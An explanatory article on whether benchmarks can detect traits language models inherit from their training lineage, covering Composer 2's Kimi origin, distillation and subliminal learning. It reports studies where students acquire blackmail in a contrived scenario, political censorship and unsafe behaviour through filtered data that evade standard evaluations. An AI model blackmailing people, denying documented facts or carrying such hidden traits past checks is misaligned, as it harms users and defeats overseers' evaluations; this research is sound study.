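# Can behavioural benchmarks detect traits a model has inherited from its training lineage?

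## What can a model inherit, and what does a benchmark measure?

A large language model is a program that produces text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on examples. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from an existing model or train on text that another model wrote. Along with skills, the new model may inherit turns of phrase, political slants or patterns of refusal that its developer never chose and may not know about. Developers and buyers mostly examine finished models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test questions, and it is not obvious that benchmarks can detect these inherited traits.

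One recent example is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor released on 19 March 2026. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, described the model as "frontier-level at coding" and gave scores of 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists mostly of bug fixes in public software projects. Cursor attributed the gains to its "first continued pretraining run". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) points out that the company did not name the model it had started from.

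A developer who goes by Fynn found the name within hours, without using any benchmark scores. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy server and read the identifier of the model it was requesting, kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. Kimi K2.5 is a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5. Fynn guessed that leaving it possible this time was an oversight, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

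Cursor confirmed it the next day. In a post reproduced in *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026), Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, wrote that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, and added, "This is why evals are very different." Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point, and Cursor now says that the successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi weights.

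Robinson's "quarter" is a share of compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training, and there is no known way to convert that into a share of behaviour. All of Composer 2's roughly one trillion weights started at the values Moonshot had given them. The figures in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) support the remark about evals, meaning test scores, on two of three benchmarks. On CursorBench, the company's own test, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. On Terminal-Bench the scores were 61.7 and 47.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it and 73.0 by Moonshot's own count. The Cursor team describes the two models' performance there as similar.

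Choosing the outside model with the nearest score would have misidentified Composer 2's ancestor on all three benchmarks in Cursor's comparison. Of the seven outside models, the closest to Composer 2 was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on CursorBench (59.1), Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual (73.8), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench (60.5). In Cursor's main figures, the true ancestor scored lowest of the seven on all three.

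### How one model descends from another

A base model is the model whose weights a developer starts from. Cursor chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its base partly on running costs and partly on internal tests of skill, which measured how well candidates predicted the company's own code, what they knew about coding and how well they kept track of a program's state. The team then put the model through continued pretraining, which is more practice at predicting text, in this case mostly code. A short round of fine-tuning followed (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks and the training strengthened whatever earned a reward. Each stage adjusted Moonshot's existing weights, so a habit that none of the later training counteracted could well have remained.

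Kimi K2.5 was itself built on an earlier model. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes continuing that model's pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text and image. A user of Composer 2 is therefore at least two steps away from whoever made the original training choices.

A model can also descend from another through training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, only enough of its outputs. According to *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distil R1, its model for step-by-step reasoning, into six smaller models. Four of these students started from the weights of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two from Llama, the family of the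 American company Meta. Each student therefore descends from a Qwen or Llama model through its weights and from R1 through its training data. A model's training lineage is all the models it descends from, whether through copied weights or through training data they generated.

It matters which way a trait would have to travel. A developer who copies weights gets everything the base model had, wanted or not, and the open question is how much of it later training removed. A student that starts from other weights has none of the teacher's habits except by coincidence, and can only pick up what the teacher's text somehow carries. (What text can carry is stranger than it sounds. In subliminal learning, which the next section covers, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data whose content has nothing to do with that trait.)

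A provider can place a filter between a model and the public, so some of what a user sees may come from software outside the weights. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of political refusals in ten models, distinguishes restrictions in the serving software, which affect only the provider's own service, from restrictions in the weights, which carry over to every copy and fine-tune. The study's experiments could not separate the two. A refusal on Moonshot's website, for example, would therefore be weak evidence about the weights that Cursor took.

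### What a benchmark asks

A benchmark uses a fixed rule to score a model's responses to a fixed set of items, then averages the scores. Very different models can get the same average score. For example, two models that each solve 50 out of 100 tasks may have no solved task in common. A model's item-level answers, meaning its answers to the individual questions, contain much more information than its average score. A later section discusses whether that information is enough to identify an ancestor.

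Capability benchmarks measure whether a model can do something. In one CursorBench task, which the Cursor team took from a real working session, a user complains that the second and third attempts at an operation succeeded, but the program still ended with an error message that all three had failed. The model receives the code and the server logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a build tool, which translated the code so that an error from an earlier attempt was kept and raised again after a later attempt succeeded. The model's answer is correct if it finds this bug. Cursor runs the whole set of tasks several times and reports the percentage of correct results.

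Safety benchmarks test whether a model will do something it should not. A typical item requests hacking methods, and the right response is to decline. Because refusals vary in form, a second language model, the judge model, usually grades the responses. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a large current example. Every model answers the same 88 English safety tasks, which yield 16,458 scored samples per model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra grades each final answer. The family's predecessor and two outside models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, go through the same procedure for comparison. Another 311 tasks test the K2-Horizon models as agents with a browser, files and code. Some are plainly malicious, some hide hostile instructions in material the agent reads, and some are harmless, to check that the model still does ordinary work.

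What a benchmark detects depends on its scoring rule as much as on its items. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts on Chinese political subjects to which R1 gives a censored reply. R1 declines to answer only 2.7 per cent of them. For the rest, it skips its usual reasoning and produces a stock statement favourable to the Chinese government's position. A judge told to count refusals would therefore miss nearly all of the censored replies.

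### Ancestry and traits

Researchers can use a behavioural test to look for either ancestry or a trait. Ancestry means that one model descends from another. Statistical tests for ancestry, called provenance tests, look for a fingerprint, which is a pattern in the outputs that marks descent whether or not it matters to users. A trait is a tendency to behave in a particular way, such as R1's stock statements about Taiwan. A model's trait is inherited only if an ancestor had it too and the model has it for that reason.

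Models distilled from a censored parent often show little of its censorship, at least in the R1 family. Naseh and colleagues gave their 10,030 prompts to the six distilled students, and each student gave censored replies to between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of them, or roughly 15 to 30 prompts. One of these few replies plainly reveals the student's ancestry. The student, built on Qwen or Llama weights, identifies itself in its reasoning as DeepSeek-R1, an assistant from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then declines to discuss Tiananmen Square.

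It is less certain why so little of the censorship carried over. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contained very few censored answers, since distillation can pass on censorship when the training data includes examples of it. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a Qwen model on the mixture, the resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan.

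Copying a model's weights doesn't guarantee that its traits will persist either. The American company Perplexity AI made R1-1776 by training R1's weights further with 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues found no censored replies when they tested R1-1776 on the same 10,030 prompts. As *What a Model Refuses* states, restrictions in the weights go along with every copy, but further training can remove them.

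In the R1 family, one ancestor also shows much less of the trait than its descendant. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, gave censored replies to about 13 per cent of the prompts. R1's rate is 100 per cent because Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censors, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Even so, it suggests that much of R1's censorship came from something DeepSeek did later, and a user who attributed it to V3 would be mostly wrong.

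Models can also share a trait without inheriting it, for several ordinary reasons. One is that developers follow similar rules about harm. Before building their own collection, Naseh and colleagues tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. R1 censored many of them, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83 per cent, because a large fraction of the prompts asked for something harmful and happened to mention China.

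Developers also share audiences and governments. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages, and looked for omissions as well as refusals. They found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. Two Chinese companies could therefore produce models with similar omissions and refusals even if neither had used the other's models.

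Different developers also train models on some of the same data. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words that a program learns from text, from Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, and the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The embeddings differed politically in ways that reflected the censorship, and simple classifiers trained on the two sources labelled some of the same news headlines differently. Any two models that learned from Baidu Baike could therefore share its slant, even if neither descended from the other.

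The strength of a shared trait as evidence of descent therefore depends on how often true descendants show it, divided by how often unrelated models do. If o3-mini-high is a fair stand-in for unrelated models, a censored reply to a prompt from the older set can favour descent from R1 by a factor of at most 1/0.83, or about 1.2, which is very weak evidence. The remedy is to give the same test to an unrelated model as a control. Naseh and colleagues used three controls (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and a small Llama model) and discarded every prompt that any of them flagged as unsafe. This accounts for shared rules about harm, but it does much less to account for a shared audience or shared data, because all three controls come from American companies. A second Chinese model might have shared R1's habits without sharing any of its ancestry.

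Composer 2 is known to descend from Kimi K2.5, but it is unclear which traits it inherited. One possibility is a tendency to agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a US government test of an earlier Kimi model, measured this tendency alongside capabilities and found that the model's answers agreed with an average of about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Kimi K2.5 may or may not share this tendency, and Cursor's long training on code may have changed it. The Cursor team describes coding benchmarks and evaluations of ambiguous requests, instruction following, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions, but a model could do well on all of them and still have the tendency.

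## What evidence is there that traits are inherited?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train the same student model several times and change only the teacher. If two students start from the same weights and learn from answers to the same questions, but one picks up a habit that only its own teacher had, that teacher's answers must have caused it. Researchers cannot isolate the cause this way in a finished model such as Composer 2, because it differs from its relatives in too many ways.

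### Changing only the teacher

In June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally, published an informal report on an experiment of this kind. Developers often try to remove an unwanted behaviour by deleting examples of it from the fine-tuning data, but the team had found that this works surprisingly badly. To find out why, it studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after fine-tuning and other models lack.

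The first trait was date confusion. The team used 800 prompts asking the model to summarise documents dated 2026, and a judge model counted how often the model doubted that the year was 2026. The second was blackmail, which the team tested with a modified version of a contrived scenario where a model handling a company's email can use an executive's affair as leverage. The third was negative emotion. The team repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge rated the emotion in the model's replies from 0 to 10.

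The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, a fully open American model, and assembled four sets of answers to them. One set was the original answers from that data, which QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and DeepSeek R1 wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) each wrote one of the other three. The team then trained a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash on each set, starting each time from the version before any fine-tuning.

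Whether the student showed date confusion and blackmail depended on its teacher. Gemini 3 Flash showed both after learning from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but neither persisted when it learned from Olmo's original answers to the same prompts. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's scores also moved towards the teacher's. Skill could explain part of the blackmail result, since a model has to notice an opportunity for blackmail before it can take it. But the student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and it had the lowest blackmail rate in runs where the students did notice.

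Negative emotion behaved differently. It fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts with Olmo's, and after that it hardly mattered who had written the answers. Some of it may be inherited through copied pretrained weights. After the Gemini and Olmo base models had both learned from Olmo's data, the Gemini one still showed clearly more negative emotion.

The team then looked for the training examples responsible. A judge model picked out 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 where either answer involved roleplay. Training on Gemini's answers to the date prompts and Olmo's answers to everything else produced date confusion, but the trait did not appear when the two sources were swapped. The roleplay prompts had the same effect on blackmail. Yet when the team deleted either group of prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the corresponding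 trait was almost unchanged.

The date prompts cannot be the only source of date confusion, because the student also picks it up from the other 9,266 prompts. Olmo's answers seem to work as counterexamples, showing the student what to do when a date comes up and overriding what it would have inferred from the rest of Gemini's answers. Without the date prompts, the student has no guidance on dates and falls back on behaviour that fits the remaining answers. For blackmail, the team thinks Gemini has a general propensity to roleplay, and that a student that acquires it will also blackmail when a scenario invites it. Blackmail was also easier to induce, as using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, raised its rate.

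### The same pattern in other model families

An independent replication measured the pattern in openly available models. In the blackmail test, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in almost every run of the scenario, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The student blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs (4.7 per cent) before training and in 116 of 450 runs (about 26 per cent) after fine-tuning on Gemma's answers to 20,000 Olmo-style prompts. Removing the 844 roleplay prompts left the rate at 26.2 per cent. Keeping those prompts but substituting answers from a Qwen model that rarely blackmails lowered the rate to 8.7 per cent.

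The trait did not transfer to every student. When a Qwen base model learned from the same teacher, it blackmailed in at most 1 per cent of runs. (The replication left out date confusion, because a brief search turned up no available teacher that had it.)

The result for political censorship is more striking because so little of the training data concerned it. The teacher, a Qwen model, denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. The student, a small Llama model, denied about 1 per cent before training. A classifier searched the 20,000 training examples for anything sensitive about China and flagged four. A student trained without those four still denied about 35 per cent of the facts. As with blackmail, deleting examples failed but adding better answers worked. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from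 a Gemma model cut the rate to about 5 per cent, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48 per cent. The slant may have come through answers about politics in general, which a filter for China would not catch.

This makes it harder to explain why DeepSeek R1's students showed almost no censorship. The Llama student still denied a third of the facts, though its training data contained practically no censored answers. The two studies used different models and measurements. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock statements, whereas the replication counted denials of particular facts, which a model can make without giving a reply that looks censored. Even so, a lack of censored answers in the R1 students' training data, which had seemed the likeliest reason, can no longer be the whole explanation.

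In the replication, students also inherited negative emotion from their teacher, which had not happened at Google. A Qwen base model that learned from Gemma 3 27B, one of the models that most readily express discouragement, became more negative than a copy that learned from a Llama model, even after a filter had removed every training example with detectable negative emotion. A stricter filter, which removed about twice as many examples, hardly reduced the effect. The inherited emotion was much milder than the teacher's, with most of the emotional replies scoring between 1 and 4 out of 10. Whether a trait is inherited therefore seems to depend on the teacher, student and prompts, so one experiment that finds no inheritance is weak evidence about the trait in general.

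### Traits carried by lists of numbers

The teachers in the experiments so far wrote ordinary prose, which has plenty of room for hints that a filter might miss. Subliminal learning experiments use data with almost no room for such hints. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of these lists. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the prompt about cats.

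Afterwards the researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each. In one of Nief and colleagues' settings, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming a cat rose from 9.5 per cent before training to 39 per cent after.

The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven new kinds of data. Five were random lists of words: people's names, colours, minerals, chemical elements and musical instruments. The other two were step-by-step answers to common-sense questions and summaries of news stories. The team removed references to the animal with fixed rules and then with a judge model. They trained each student on 10,000 examples and compared it with a control student whose teacher had a neutral system prompt.

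All seven kinds of data transmitted a preference for at least some animals, but the strength varied. Lists of names transmitted the preference well for all nine animals. News summaries from a whale-loving teacher produced a student that named whales almost 100 per cent of the time, while summaries from a giraffe-loving teacher had no effect. Egan and colleagues do not explain the difference. They mainly aimed to develop a method for recovering an unknown trait from the changes in a student's weights, which a later section covers.

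### Why one training step moves the student towards the teacher

Egan and colleagues also restate Cloud and colleagues' theorem that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version takes only a few lines.

Call the student's starting weights θ, and suppose the teacher's weights are θ + d, where d is the small displacement that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the Jacobian of the model's outputs, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On a given set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training aims to reduce half the square of this difference, the error rises fastest in the direction −JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Training moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount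 set by a small positive number η:

step = η JᵀJd

To see whether this step leads towards the teacher, take its inner product with d, which is positive when two directions broadly agree:

d · step = η dᵀJᵀJd = η |Jd|²

A squared length is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher. The subject of the prompts is not part of the calculation, so lists of numbers work as well as essays about cats, as long as the teacher's outputs on them differ at all from the student's.

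The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. A student that starts from different weights has a different Jacobian, K, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait. Its step is Kᵀ times that whole difference, so the step's inner product with d can be positive or negative.

A student can also move towards its teacher's weights without acquiring the teacher's visible traits. Suppose a model has only two weights, and its output on number lists depends only on the first, so that J = (1, 0). If the teacher's displacement is d = (1, 3), the student's step is η(1, 0), and its inner product with d is η, which is positive, as expected. If the model's preference for cats equals its second weight minus its first, the teacher's preference rises by 2, but the student's falls by η even though the student has moved towards the teacher.

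The guarantee covers only one training step, but real training takes thousands. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) extends the analysis to many steps by splitting each update into parts. One part can never point away from the teacher's objective. The others act like random noise, which is larger than the first part at any single step but tends to cancel over many steps. The first part accumulates, so the student slowly drifts towards the teacher. This argument assumes that the Jacobian changes slowly during training, which is plausible for very large networks but not certain.

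The theorem also predicts nothing about the usual experiment, in which the teacher has a system prompt about cats, for example, but exactly the same weights as the student, so d is zero. It applies directly only when the teacher's weights have changed, for instance through fine-tuning. Teachers with changed weights do pass on traits, but most of the published results concern prompted teachers.

### A system prompt as a direction inside the model

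Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for cases where a prompt gives the teacher its trait. As a model processes text, its intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. Adding another fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a particular behaviour. The researchers propose that a system prompt about cats acts much like a steering vector, and that a student trained to imitate the number sequences the teacher writes ends up with a similar vector built into its weights.

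To test this, Blank and colleagues compared two vectors. The teacher's vector was the average change in its activations when the prompt about the animal replaced a neutral one. The student's vector was the average change in its activations caused by fine-tuning. The two vectors grew steadily more similar during training, while the vector of a student trained on neutral number lists showed almost no similarity to the teacher's.

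Blank and colleagues then tested each vector by adding or removing it. When they kept the teacher's system prompt but removed its vector while the teacher wrote the lists, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the system prompt and added the vector instead, students acquired the trait. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model raised the rate of the trait, and undoing the change along that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the effect. They acknowledge that the vector does not explain the rest.

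The explanation predicts which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, the team measured how well the teacher's vector made an untrained model name that animal, and how strongly a student acquired the preference from number lists. The two measures had a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the untrained model, and none of those four preferences transferred. The kind of data must also matter, since in Egan and colleagues' experiments the same model picked up preferences far more readily from some tasks than from others.

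This explanation also suggests why subliminal learning mostly fails between unrelated models. A steering vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, which a filter can remove from the training data, but it also has meaningless side effects, such as making certain numbers slightly more likely. A student from the same base model can reproduce those side effects most easily by learning the vector, which also makes it love cats. In another model, the vector for cats has different side effects. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the number lists that Qwen had written under the same traits.

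Other researchers have looked for the signal in the data. Zur and colleagues proposed that certain numbers are entangled with certain animals, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a particular number more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer still occurs without the entangled numbers, and pointed instead to the rare places where teachers with different preferences would choose different next numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, hiding those places from the student during training eliminates the effect. These findings about where the signal occurs in the lists are compatible with the steering-vector account, which describes what the student learns from it.

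### When the student acquires a related trait

A student does not always end up with its teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on the outputs of teachers that each had a preference for one of 30 colours, cities or animals, then measured how much more likely each of the 30 answers had become. When the teacher preferred emerald, the likelihood of the student answering "green" rose more than that of it answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 such tests (75.3 per cent) across five model families, at least one other answer rose more than the teacher's preferred one. In 508 of the 900, at least one of the answers that did so was from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as a colour of similar hue.

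The teacher's own trait came top in about 25 per cent of tests. If all 30 answers had been equally likely to come top, it would have done so in about 3 per cent, so the students clearly picked up something specific. But a tester who asked only about the teacher's trait would often have missed the largest change.

In one case, where the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's probabilities of answering red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion all rose together at first, but red later rose much further. Red finished 10.89 nats above a control student, a roughly 50,000-fold increase in probability, while vermilion rose by 0.16 nats, or about 17 per cent. These are changes relative to a starting point, so a rare answer can become far more likely and still be rare, though Zhao and Zhong report that the general finding also holds for final probabilities.

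More data can bring the student closer to the teacher's exact trait. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that a student trained on a small amount of data from a teacher that favoured tigers could end up favouring lions. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's animal stood out above all alternatives in 2 of 16 cases, and with 40,000 it did so in 14. When the researchers held the total amount of training fixed, students did better with many different examples than with a few repeated ones.

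Dong and colleagues found that a harmful trait, like the animal preferences, grew stronger in students trained on more examples. They prompted a teacher to be malicious, had it write unrelated data, trained students on that data, and tested them on 300 safety prompts. Five people rated the replies without knowing which model was which. By majority vote, 3.3 per cent of the control student's replies were unsafe, compared with 11.7 per cent for a student trained on 10,000 examples and 38 per cent for a student trained on 40,000.

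These results complicate the idea of an inherited trait, because the change in the student came from the emerald teacher, which may have had no particular preference for green. A behavioural test for inheritance therefore has to measure related traits as well as the suspected one.

### Is the effect an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in a model's tables of weights. LoRA leaves each table W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, so that the new weights are W₀ + (α/r)BA. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α scales the change. A table of weights can have thousands of rows, so a rank of 8 severely restricts the change.

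Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of this restriction. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. Students of the cat-loving teacher named cats in 10.7 per cent of answers at rank 2, 39 per cent at rank 8 and 1.2 per cent at rank 256. For wolves, the peak was 50.4 per cent at rank 32. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and a Llama model showed almost none at any rank. The effect also generally vanished when the testing and training system prompts differed (see the next section). Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably.

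Many of the successful replications also used LoRA, so they cannot be used to answer this objection. Egan and colleagues worked only with Qwen2.5-7B at rank 8. Zhao and Zhong covered five model families, also at rank 8, and Dong and colleagues used a LoRA recipe in all their main experiments. Together, these studies show the effect across many tasks, traits and models, but only under the kind of training where Nief and colleagues would expect it. Blank and colleagues tried full fine-tuning on three models, and the effect did not appear in any of them.

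In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank. Low ranks need larger steps, so the lowest-rank students had barely changed during training. Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with the shared rate, but when they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the rise disappeared. The effect was then strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily up to rank 256. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned one.

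This corrects the shape of the curve but leaves full fine-tuning at the bottom of it. More data changed that. With 500,000 different examples, the preference transferred strongly at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small set did not have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 examples, the high-rank students were still below the level reached with two passes over 25,800 examples.

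Feng and colleagues think that the preference is a simple change to the model, so anything that discourages complicated changes favours it. A low rank discourages them, and so does a large dataset, because memorising half a million lists is harder than learning what they have in common. Consistent with this explanation, high-rank students that had barely acquired the preference did acquire it once the team penalised large changes to the weights.

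Two other papers also found transfer under full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) gave the teacher its preference through a trained steering vector instead of a system prompt. The preference transferred, including in Llama and Phi models where prompted teachers had failed. A vector optimised for the purpose is probably a stronger signal than a trait a teacher happens to have, so this result is better evidence that transfer can happen than that it usually does. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used 100,000 number lists with Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text. The log-probability of the trait answer rose almost as much at rank 256 as at rank 8 (3.42 nats against 3.87), and fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher still produced cats more often than the original model.

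Subliminal learning therefore does not depend on LoRA, but full fine-tuning does not usually produce a visible preference when the teacher is prompted and the student is trained on tens of thousands of examples. Feng and colleagues also report each student at the learning rate where the trait was strongest. That is a fair way to show that transfer can occur, but a developer who chose settings for other reasons might see less of it.

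Companies already distil models with as much data as subliminal learning needs. DeepSeek used more than 500,000 samples to distil R1. But the student models did not start from the same weights as R1, so the other main condition for subliminal learning was not met.

### Whether subliminal learning explains the Gemini traits

The Google DeepMind team doubts that subliminal learning explains its own results, mainly because the same condition is missing. Gemini 3 Flash and its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, started training from different initial weights. In that case the one-step argument doesn't guarantee that traits transfer, and experiments between unrelated models mostly find little transfer.

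In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a student can inherit a trait without training on a teacher's text. Students wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. Kim and Choi then trained the students to earn higher scores. The students picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, though the shifts were small. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

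Some transfer can occur without shared weights, however. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models, and Dong and colleagues found some even after subtracting the effect of a matched teacher without the trait. When models start from different weights, subliminal learning is unlikely to explain traits as strong as Gemini's, but it could still contribute a little.

The team's other reason is that simple copying should have produced similar rates in student and teacher, but Gemini 3 Flash showed less date confusion and more blackmail than its teachers. This is weaker evidence, because the theory of subliminal learning does not imply that the rates should match, and Zhao and Zhong's students often overshot on one trait while barely changing on another.

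The teacher swaps provide better evidence that the subject of the answers mattered. The 734 prompts that mention dates had far more influence on date confusion than an equal number of other prompts. When the Google DeepMind team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Of all the selections the team tried, only the date prompts departed clearly from that trend.

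That leaves explanations in which the content carries the trait in a form that filters miss. The simplest is that some answers that pass the filters show the behaviour too mildly for a judge model to flag, and the student generalises from them. Something similar happened in an experiment known as phantom transfer. Teachers with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions, and the preference passed to students of other model families despite heavy filtering. Feng and colleagues report that the filtered answers still contained faint traces of the preference, which people and judge models could often identify by reading the data.

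A second possibility is that the student infers from its training data what sort of assistant would write such answers, then adopts that character's other habits. The Google DeepMind team counts the smooth rise in date confusion as mild support for this idea. A simple version, in which the student just learns to be Gemini, does not fit the results, because the three traits would then have moved together. The independent replication tested a related idea by deleting every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma. The student no longer identified itself as a Gemma model, but it was just as negative as before.

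## Why can a model with an inherited trait pass a standard benchmark?

The researchers who found blackmail and censorship in their student models had chosen tests for those traits in advance. Most developers run standard benchmarks instead, and a model can do well on all of them while keeping a trait from its lineage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models in the American economy, warns that their behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A model with an inherited trait can pass because the questions are unrelated to the trait, the test conditions don't bring it out, the model is too weak to show it in the test, or averaging hides it in the overall score.

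A model may also pass because it doesn't have the trait. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. A model distilled from it answered the same question by describing "internment-type facilities". It is hard to tell this case apart from one where the model has the trait but the test missed it.

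### Questions that have nothing to do with the trait

The simplest reason is that none of the benchmark's questions test for the trait. For example, Naseh and colleagues found that the Qwen student that learned to censor Taiwan from 30 examples and a student trained without those examples had similar scores on three standard capability benchmarks.

The benchmark scores would have given a developer no reason to ask the model about Taiwan. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the score rose from 16.7 to 20.0 per cent, which is one more problem solved. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 41.9 to 43.4 per cent. Only the MATH-500 score fell, from 84.6 to 81.2 per cent, or 17 questions out of 500. That fall is poor evidence of censorship, because a student with a single censored example in its training data had already dropped to 81.0 per cent,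 and the score did not keep falling as the researchers added more.

Students trained on more censored examples more often gave a final answer without any reasoning, even on biology, chemistry and physics questions. R1 does the same when it censors. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would not detect this, since an answer without reasoning can still be correct.

Benchmark scores can also stay the same when a trait is removed. Egan and colleagues estimated the direction in a student model's weight changes that carried its preference for an animal, then removed that direction to varying degrees. On every task where they could measure performance, some degree of removal eliminated the preference while the task score stayed the same, so the score could not be used to tell whether the student had the preference.

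Comparisons between finished models are less controlled, but they also suggest that capability scores don't show how censored a model is. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Yet on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5 and R1-0528 scored 36.0. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Kimi scored 89.3, R1-0528 scored 89.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8.

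Even a test written for political slant can cover the wrong subjects. A Chinese model's slant also affects its answers about other countries, so a test that asks only about China would miss some of it. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. This depended more on the topic than on the country, and the pattern appeared regardless of a country's relations with China.

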